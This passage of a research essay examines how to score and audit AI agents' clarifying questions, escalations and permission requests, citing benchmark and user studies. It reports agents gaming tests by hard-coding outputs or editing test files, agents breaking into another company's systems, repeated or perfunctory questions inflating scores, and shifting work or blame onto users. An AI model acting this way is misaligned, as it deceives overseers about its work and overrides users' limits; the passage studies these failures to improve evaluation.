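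The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human allows actions at random, deferring does no better than choosing the better of acting and stopping. If the robot already knows what the action is worth, it gains nothing by waiting and does worse whenever the human chooses wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

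Suppose an agent finds a cheap nonrefundable fare. Buying it is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.8 and −40 with probability 0.2, say because the user might have to cancel. Then:

acting without asking = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0

asking a user who blocks every bad purchase = 0.8 × 10 = 8

asking a user who approves a share *a* of bad purchases = 8 − 0.2 × 40 × *a* = 8 − 8*a*

These figures assume that the user approves every good purchase. If the user approves only a share *g* of them, asking is worth 8(*g* − *a*). The difference *g* − *a* is like an agent's selectivity, but it measures how well the user tells good requests from bad ones. Asking is worth nothing if the user approves everything or decides by flipping a coin.

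We can compare two scores with the value to the user. The first gives 1 point for each request. The second counts any purchase the user approved as a success worth 10, so it comes to 8 + 2*a*.

| Bad purchases the user approves | Value to the user | Score that pays for the request | Score that treats approval as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1 | 9.8 |
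| All | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The first score gives the agent the same reward however carelessly the user decides. The second is worse because it rises as the user becomes less attentive, which gives the agent a reason to make its requests long, vague or badly timed. If each request takes one point's worth of the user's effort, asking stops being worthwhile once the user approves more than 87.5% of the bad purchases, but neither score would reflect this.

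### Tasks in which the user has tools too

Sometimes the user has to do part of the work. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built telephone-support tasks with "dual control", meaning that both the agent and the user can change things. The agent can look up and edit the carrier's customer records. The simulated user has a mock phone with 30 functions, such as reading the status bar or turning off airplane mode. If a customer's mobile data has stopped working, the agent may need to enable roaming on its side and get the customer to change a setting on the phone. A program then checks whether the connection works.

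In these tasks, asking the user to do something is often correct, and each party's tools show which work belongs to it. The difficulty is keeping the simulated user from doing too much. The user was played by GPT-4.1, which was also one of the agents tested. With enough tools and freedom, it might have diagnosed the fault itself, so an agent could have passed by saying "Please fix your phone."

Barres and colleagues therefore aimed for a "complexity asymmetry", in which the user still needs the agent's help. The user's tools return only what a person would see on the screen, and the user reacts to the agent's requests instead of planning a repair. *T1-Bench* (2026) similarly bars its simulated customer from behaving like an assistant. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, lets its simulated customer see only messages, cards and page results, so the customer can't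 reveal a result that the agent has yet to produce.

A language model simulating the user may ignore an instruction not to help. Denying the user access to the airline's database or the carrier's records prevents such help more reliably, which is a good reason to prefer domains with this restriction when scoring deference. The restriction also made the simulation more reliable here. Reviewers found mistakes by the simulated user in 16% of the telephone conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline tasks, where only the agent has tools.

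Barres and colleagues also ran the telephone tasks without a user, giving the agent every tool and a summary of the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than when it had to guide a user, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Both are 2025 models, so the gap may be different now, but the comparison shows whether an agent fails because it can't solve the problem or because it can't explain the solution.

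The final check still doesn't measure how much work the user does. An agent that has the user try every setting passes, and so does one that has them try only the two that matter. Every task comes with a known list of steps that solve it, so a developer could count the user's actions and deduct points for any beyond the number the solution required.

### An escalation channel for broken tasks

An agent may also have good reason to refer a problem with the task itself to someone else. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents nine programming problems with defective tests, most of which rejected valid solutions. The agents could cheat by writing the expected outputs into their programs or editing the test files.

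Gomez varied whether models had an escalation tool, which sent a report to a human reviewer, and whether they had a written policy prohibiting cheating. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times in each of the four conditions, for 360 runs per condition. With neither measure in place, every model cheated in at least 8% of its runs.

| Condition | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report | Problems solved |
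|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool | 50.6% |
| Escalation tool only | 15.0% | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | No tool | 53.1% |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% | 52.5% |

"Solved" means that a separate checker confirmed the solution, regardless of the defective tests' results. With both measures in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tool to send a report in 53% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 47%, Claude Fable 5 in 18% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

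These problems had correct solutions, so an agent could have used a report to avoid work it was able to do. Gomez looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that reported most often. Ten of its 24 reports in the combined condition came with a correct solution. The runs with reports that Gomez examined also tended to be longer than those without, which would be unexpected if the agent were giving up. The model's overall solve rate fell from 55.6% to 53.3%, a difference of one run in 45. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but 45 runs are also too few to rule out a moderate loss.

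The tool probably helped because it required each report to describe the problem, list what the agent had tried and recommend what the reviewer should do. The agent therefore had to finish the diagnosis before it could send a report. Of 154 reports, 153 named the real defect. In two runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a hard-coded shortcut and also sent a report. These are the closest cases in the data to using a report as cover, but Gomez sees no strategy in them, and neither shortcut passed all the tests.

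A more serious gap is that Gomez ran nine sound problems only in the condition with neither measure, so nobody knows how often the agents would have reported a problem that had nothing wrong with it. In the combined condition, the instructions also encouraged reporting by telling agents that "Escalating a task is not considered failing to complete it." After a report, the tool replied that the agent needn't make any further attempts.

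None of these agents trained on a reward for reporting, but future agents may. Gomez describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, given impossible tasks in a security test, broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then proposed training graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

Suppose a solution earns 1 point and a defect report earns *r* points instead. An agent with a 50% chance of solving the problem scores higher on average by handing it back whenever *r* is above 0.5, unless the grader checks that the defect is real. If a confirmed report earned points in addition to those for the solution, the agent would lose nothing by reporting and would still have a reason to finish. Gemini did both ten times, which suggests that this is reasonable to ask of an agent, at least when only the tests are broken.

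### What agents ask for in use

Most public evidence on deployed agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 turns that users did not interrupt, using Claude to classify why the agent stopped. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to request diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval for an action in 11%.

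Some of these requests could be responsibility shifting. An agent is right to ask the user to run a test if only the user has the necessary machine, but it is passing on its own work if it could have run the test itself. The categories don't distinguish between these cases. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it had some sense of when it needed help. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

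There is better evidence about how people respond. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an individual action. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions were probably safe. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

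In the nonrefundable fare example, asking is worth 1.1 points instead of 8 if the user catches 13.6% of bad purchases. The value is about 1.4 points at the early rate and 0.4 at the late one, so at the late rate asking wouldn't justify one point of effort.

In the off-switch paper's model of human error, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, and even a very error-prone human approves a harmful action less than half the time. The testers approved an obviously harmful one 86% of the time, presumably because many of them weren't reading. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, a classifier that reviews actions in the user's place and blocked 89% of the same commands.

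For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

The way agents ask for approval is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, notes that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script contains something harmful. People pay more attention when they have something they can judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, though a plan also gives them more to disagree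 with.

Many users avoid permission prompts by giving blanket approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that designers should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A developer who used approvals as a training reward would make this mistake on a large scale, since nearly every request would earn the reward.

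### How often to ask

The argument for frequent questions is that an agent that continues on a wrong assumption can leave the user with more work than an interruption would have caused. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes a user complaint about a coding agent that committed and pushed its changes, making them available to others, without asking whether the user wanted that. The paper also has a category for complaints about agents that escalate too much.

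Approving actions in advance isn't obviously safer than approving them one at a time. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than asking them about each action or having a model review it. But people had explicitly approved most of the overreach at the time.

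The main argument against frequent questions is that they make each other less useful. If 50 unnecessary requests reduce the user's chance of catching a bad purchase from 17% to 5%, the next important request is worth about 0.4 points instead of 1.4. A fixed deduction for each question covers the user's time but not this loss. The programmer Simon Willison agrees with Anthropic that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he adds that a classifier blocking 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through.

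This evidence of fatigue comes from permission requests, not from questions about what the user wants. If a user says "Friday", only they know which Friday they meant, and they have to answer with a date instead of clicking "OK". Asking these questions often is easier to defend than asking for permission often, although *Is That Clear?* found that answering them can also make people review the result less carefully.

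Developers can also reduce an agent's need to ask before acting, for example by making its mistakes easy to undo. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents' actions should be bounded, observable or reversible.

### Blame for approved errors

Writers on responsibility disagree about what a user's consent covers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that agreeing to use an agent service transfers responsibility for safe use to the user and leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. *Agentic AI* (2025) warns that users could be blamed for decisions they barely understood or controlled. The case of the testers who approved dangerous commands gives weight to this concern, because their approval is weak evidence of what they intended.

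Training can make an agent shift work to the user, as it did with Sun and colleagues' "lazy" agent. Searches have found no study in which training made an agent shift blame to the user. But a developer can easily create an incentive to shift blame by accident, by excusing errors that the user approved.

The remedy is to penalize the agent for an error whether or not the user approved it. In the fare example, the agent would then earn 8 − 8*a* by asking, the same as the user, and would do better by writing requests that help the user spot a bad purchase. This works only if the simulated user sometimes refuses. If they approve everything, asking earns the agent no more than acting alone, and any deduction for questions would teach it not to ask.

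An experiment could test for blame shifting directly. A developer would train two copies of an agent with the same simulated user, penalizing only the second copy for errors the user had approved. If the first copy learned to hide its guesses in long lists of details and the second learned to point them out, the difference in reward would be the likely cause.

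## Checking whether a higher score is a real improvement

If training raises an agent's Ask-F1, the agent may have become better at noticing what a request leaves out, or it may have learned to exploit the score. A developer can investigate by rerunning the agent under changed conditions and then testing it with people. Any single suspicious result can have an innocent explanation, so the developer needs several checks to support either conclusion.

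### Withhold or replace the answer

If the user's answer makes no difference to what the agent does, the question was perfunctory. To test this, a developer can copy a conversation just after the agent's question and continue it several times with the real answer and several times with "I can't say." If the real answer is "the 11th" and the agent books the 11th either way, it may not have needed to ask, but it may also have guessed correctly when it got no answer. Replacing the answer with "the 18th" helps to distinguish these two cases, because an agent that uses the answer will change the booking.

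A successful run doesn't show that the agent used an answer from the user, or even got one. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), web agents had to work out which item a user meant and could ask if they were unsure. Three of the models had 64 successful runs between them. In 55 of those, the agent picked the item while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices. Only three successes followed an answer that settled which item the user meant.

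It also helps to know how well the agent does when nothing is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) runs each agent on a complete task, on a damaged version where it can ask questions, and on the same damaged version where it can't. If an agent often fails the complete task, answers to its questions can't help it much.

When a user's answer doesn't change the result, one innocent explanation is that the agent may have carried out the task poorly. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion of requests in users' own words fell from 0.434 to 0.421. Across all nine models they tested, 59.9% of the runs that scored below the original request failed because the agent acted on what the user had said but still got it wrong. An answer can also make the result worse. On website tasks with complete instructions,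 the forced question lowered completion from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the instructions.

Tao and colleagues use a measure that needs no reruns. For the cases where an agent asks a question, they calculate how often it asks the right one, and how often it both asks the right one and completes that step of the search. A wide gap between the two rates suggests that the agent isn't using the answers well. A narrow gap is weaker evidence that it is, since the agent might have completed the step anyway.

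### Questions that change a program's behaviour

For code, software can test whether a question matters before anyone answers it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, describe a method with three stages that works with existing models and needs no training:

1. Discovery: A model lists possible questions about a request, with two plausible answers to each. It stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new, or at a fixed limit.
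2. Qualification: The model discards questions that don't concern required behaviour or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. The question survives if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in each group must agree on the output, so a single faulty program can't create a difference.
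3. Selection: After each reply, the model chooses another surviving question or stops. It can ask up to five.

CONTRA averaged 45.4% precision, 38.0% recall and an F1 of 41.2% across four models, in a test on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones. The best alternative had an F1 of 27.3%. Repeating a successful question or asking a question on a complete task lowered precision.

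Removing parts of the method from GPT-5-mini had these effects:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.2% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Without the relevance check | 31.3% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| Without the check for existing answers | 26.5% | 32.4% | 29.1% |
| Without running programs | 28.0% | 38.9% | 32.6% |
| Without selection | 21.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

Running the programs removed many useless questions but also some that the benchmark's annotators considered important. Seven inputs can miss a real difference, and Fang and colleagues warn that a failed check doesn't prove that two answers are equivalent. The check could also pass a question the user doesn't care about, such as one about the wording of an error message, because the answer changes the output.

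An auditor could apply the same check to a trained agent's questions. If Ask-F1 rose during training while the share of questions that passed fell, the agent would probably be getting credit for questions that don't matter.

Better questions don't always produce much better programs, though. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA's F1 was 42.4%, compared with 24.1% for a simple prompt to ask or write code, but the share of final programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 was 13 points higher and the pass rate 1 point higher. Nobody had trained these models to raise F1, so gaming can't explain why the pass rate rose so much less. The models may have guessed many details correctly without asking, or failed for unrelated reasons. An auditor who finds a similar pattern in a trained agent needs more evidence before calling it gaming.

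### Count repeats and reminders separately

A rise in Ask-F1 can also come from the way the score treats questions that find nothing new. Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Prompting Assistant*, sort questions more finely. Their assistant follows a software request as a simulated developer writes it, and can ask questions before the request is finished. Each question gets one of three labels:

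- Blocker: it asks about one of the gaps in HiL-Bench's answer key.
- Reminder: it matches no gap in the key, but it is a sensible question about something that the text so far leaves open.
- Irrelevant: it is neither of these.

The question "What should happen if the payment fails?" counts as a reminder if the key doesn't list it, even if the developer would have covered payment failure in the next paragraph.

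Le and colleagues say that HiL-Bench gives credit to at most two questions about the same blocker, so its scoring code may limit repeats more than its published formula does. In the earlier 50-question example, unlimited repeats could raise Ask-F1 from 14.5% to 64% or higher. With the limit, repeating each successful question once would raise it to 25%, and further repeats would lower it.

Le and colleagues exclude reminders when they calculate Ask-F1, so the assistant doesn't lose points for sensible questions. But this also inflates the assistant's score relative to asking only at the end, because they don't look for reminders among the questions asked then. The last column below, calculated from their published percentages, counts reminders as misses.

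| Model | Asking at the end | Asking during writing, reminders left out | Asking during writing, reminders as misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4% | 59.2% | about 50% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.1% | 60.1% | about 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40.2% | 63.2% | about 54% |

Kimi's gain almost disappears and Grok's remains large. The true gains probably lie between the two counts, since some of the final questions that did not match the key must also have been sensible.

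An audit works best if it reports new blockers, repeats, reminders and irrelevant questions separately, before and after training. A sharp rise in repeats suggests gaming, unless the user's first reply was unclear. More reminders could mean that the agent is finding gaps the annotators missed, or that it has learned which questions sound sensible to the judge. Withholding the answers to the reminders would help to distinguish these two explanations.

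### Ask rates on unclear and control tasks

An agent that has learned to ask about everything will ask more often on control tasks too, so its selectivity will stay flat or fall. Reading those questions can reveal a legitimate reason for them, such as real gaps in tasks that the developer thought were complete.

CONTRA does well on this check. With Qwen3.8-27B as the model, its F1 was 19.9%, about twice Claude Code's 9.6%, yet each asked on only four of the 80 complete tasks (5%). OpenHands, another coding agent, asked on 32.5% of them and had an F1 of 10.6%.

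### Change the simulated user

A gain that depends on one simulated user should shrink with another, as it did in *LOGIGEN*. But the second user may simply be harder to work with. To allow for this, a developer can test the untrained agent with both users as well and compare the gains:

share of gain kept = (trained − untrained, with the new user) ÷ (trained − untrained, with the training user)

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this calculation. The researchers trained copies of a small chat assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on messages from real users. Language models scored the conversations, with scores reported here on a scale from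 0 to 100. The researchers then had 283 people work on a writing task with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

| Training user | Gain with that user | Gain with the other user | Share kept | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 20.0 | 12.0 | 60% | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real messages | 21.6 | 20.2 | 94% | 58.1% |

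Testing with the second simulated user correctly showed which assistant had learned more that would carry over to people. But it also showed a 12-point gain for the first assistant, which people liked no better than the untrained one. The judges may have contributed to that gain, since those that supplied the training reward also appear to have scored this comparison. These assistants weren't trained to ask questions, but a clarification score could mislead in the same way.

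When an agent's score falls with a new simulated user, the simulation can be the cause. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded sessions with coding agents, which makes them good candidates for a second test. These users imitated the recorded people better than rival simulations did, but they also tended to ask for extra work that the real person never requested, such as running the checks again. An auditor should read some of the conversations before attributing the lower score to the agent.

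### Test with people

People can judge whether an agent's questions were worth answering. An audit can reuse the τ-bench survey's items on the number of questions and the effort of answering them. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of people planning work with coding agents, recorded time, prompts and rounds of review. It also used NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and tested how well participants understood the code. Testing understanding is useful because an agent can make its user's job feel easy by getting approval for things the user hasn't read.

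If the agent has gamed the score, people will probably answer more questions and report more effort without getting better results. The same pattern can appear even without gaming when participants are acting out an unfamiliar task and don't know the answers. Suh and colleagues reduce this problem by letting people choose what to write about. Recording "I don't know" replies separately would also help.

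The timing of the survey matters because a user may not yet know that the work is wrong. Li and colleagues' simulated users thought 56% of failed website tasks had succeeded. After they saw what had changed on the site, the share fell to 27%.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones at this stage because they seldom object to a question. In Le and colleagues' study, the three simulated users accepted 93.6 to 98.5% of the assistant's questions as worth acting on. The one played by Grok accepted 334 of 339, even though the assistant increased the share of addressed blockers by only 5.7 percentage points, the smallest gain of the three.

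### A worked audit

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains an agent on Ask-F1 and tests it on 200 unclear tasks, each with four blockers, and 200 control tasks. Ask-F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The last two columns show two possible sets of results.

| Measure | Before training | Real improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Questions per unclear task | 4 | 4 | 6 |
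| Ask-F1 with repeats counted as misses | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Success with complete instructions | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| Success with answers | 40% | 58% | 41% |
| Success with answers withheld | 25% | 26% | 27% |
| Asks on unclear tasks | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Asks on control tasks | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| Success with a second simulated user | 37% | 53% | 36% |

In the "real improvement" column, answers add 32 points to the success rate, up from 15 before training. The agent does no worse than before when answers are withheld, so the larger gain doesn't come from giving up without help. It asks less often on control tasks, and it keeps 16 of its 18 points of improvement with the second user. The developer would still need to find out whether people mind the questions.

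In the "gaming" column, 5.4 of the agent's six questions match a blocker, but only 1.8 match one it hadn't already asked about. Precision has risen to 90%, while recall has risen only from 40% to 45%. Answers add 14 points, about the same as before, and the agent now asks questions on most control tasks. Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, because the agent still completes 70% of tasks when it has all the facts. To confirm that the score caused this behaviour, the developer could train another copy with a penalty for repeated questions and see whether they disappear.

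With 200 tasks, chance can easily move the difference between two success rates by up to 10 points either way. The 18-point rise is therefore convincing, but the changes of one or two points are too small to distinguish from chance. With 30 tasks, this margin would be about 25 points. Jarmak recommends comparing results task by task, which narrows the margin when the same tasks are hard for both versions.

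### Published audits

We found no published audit that includes all of these checks for an agent trained to ask questions, but several projects report some of the checks.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues' results for CLARITI come close to an answer-withholding test, because a separate agent repairs the code and removing CLARITI's questions removes only the information they obtained. The answers raised that agent's success rate three quarters of the way from its level with no answers to its level with the full report. This is strong evidence that many of the questions were useful. However, CLARITI was not tested on complete reports as controls.

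The tests of CIGAsk included controls and a change of simulated user. Li, Wu and Meng also give an example of a useless question. Before training, a prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", received the original query in different words, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compared the number of questions its models asked with the number needed, and found a weakness that the average reward did not show. The models ask questions to work out which object a user means. One model, trained by reinforcement learning with a method called ArCHer, earned an average reward of 0.918, close to that of a model trained only by imitation. But when a conversation needed two questions, the ArCHer model stopped after the right number 64.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the imitation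 model. When three were needed, the figures were 34.2% and 66.7%.

### What an audit can miss

If the same judge scores training and testing, an agent that has learned to get high scores from that judge will score well in both. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports that the tricks its models learned, including superfluous questions, worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which had not judged them in training. A second judge is therefore useful, but Jarmak cautions that models from different companies can share errors. She suggests giving a judge matched pairs of answers that differ by one serious fault, to see how often it accepts the faulty one. For clarifying questions, each pair could contain a useful question and a similar one that the user has already answered.

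An agent may also recognise from a tool for asking a human, or from the reply "irrelevant question", that its questions are being scored. It might then ask more carefully than it does in ordinary work. Developers can compare test results with logs from real use, though the tasks will differ too. None of the audits described here tested whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

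Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, consider how companies might game a benchmark of AI code reviewers, which counts a suggestion as useful if a developer acts on it. They list five methods:

- deploying the tool mainly where developers accept nearly everything
- writing suggestions that the judge will easily match to later changes
- flooding developers with trivial suggestions
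- setting up projects that ignore competitors' suggestions
- improving the tool only while someone is measuring it

Their defences include limits on how much any one project counts, a precision measure that penalises flooding developers with suggestions, checks by human experts and continuous measurement. They argue that the most sophisticated way to game the benchmark would be to make suggestions that developers act on, which is what the benchmark is meant to encourage.

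This is also a good aim for a clarification score, but it depends on how closely the measure tracks what users need. Developers might, for example, act on suggestions because they are easy to carry out. Across 11 tools, the benchmark's precision had a correlation of 0.69 with experts' ratings of accuracy, so a tool could raise even this score without becoming more useful. Under the published Ask-F1 formula, repeating a successful question is much easier than finding another blocker. Removing the credit for repeats and rewarding better results would make real improvement a more attractive way to raise the score. But if a developer trains on the audit's measures, agents can learn to game those too, so at least one check should be kept out of training.
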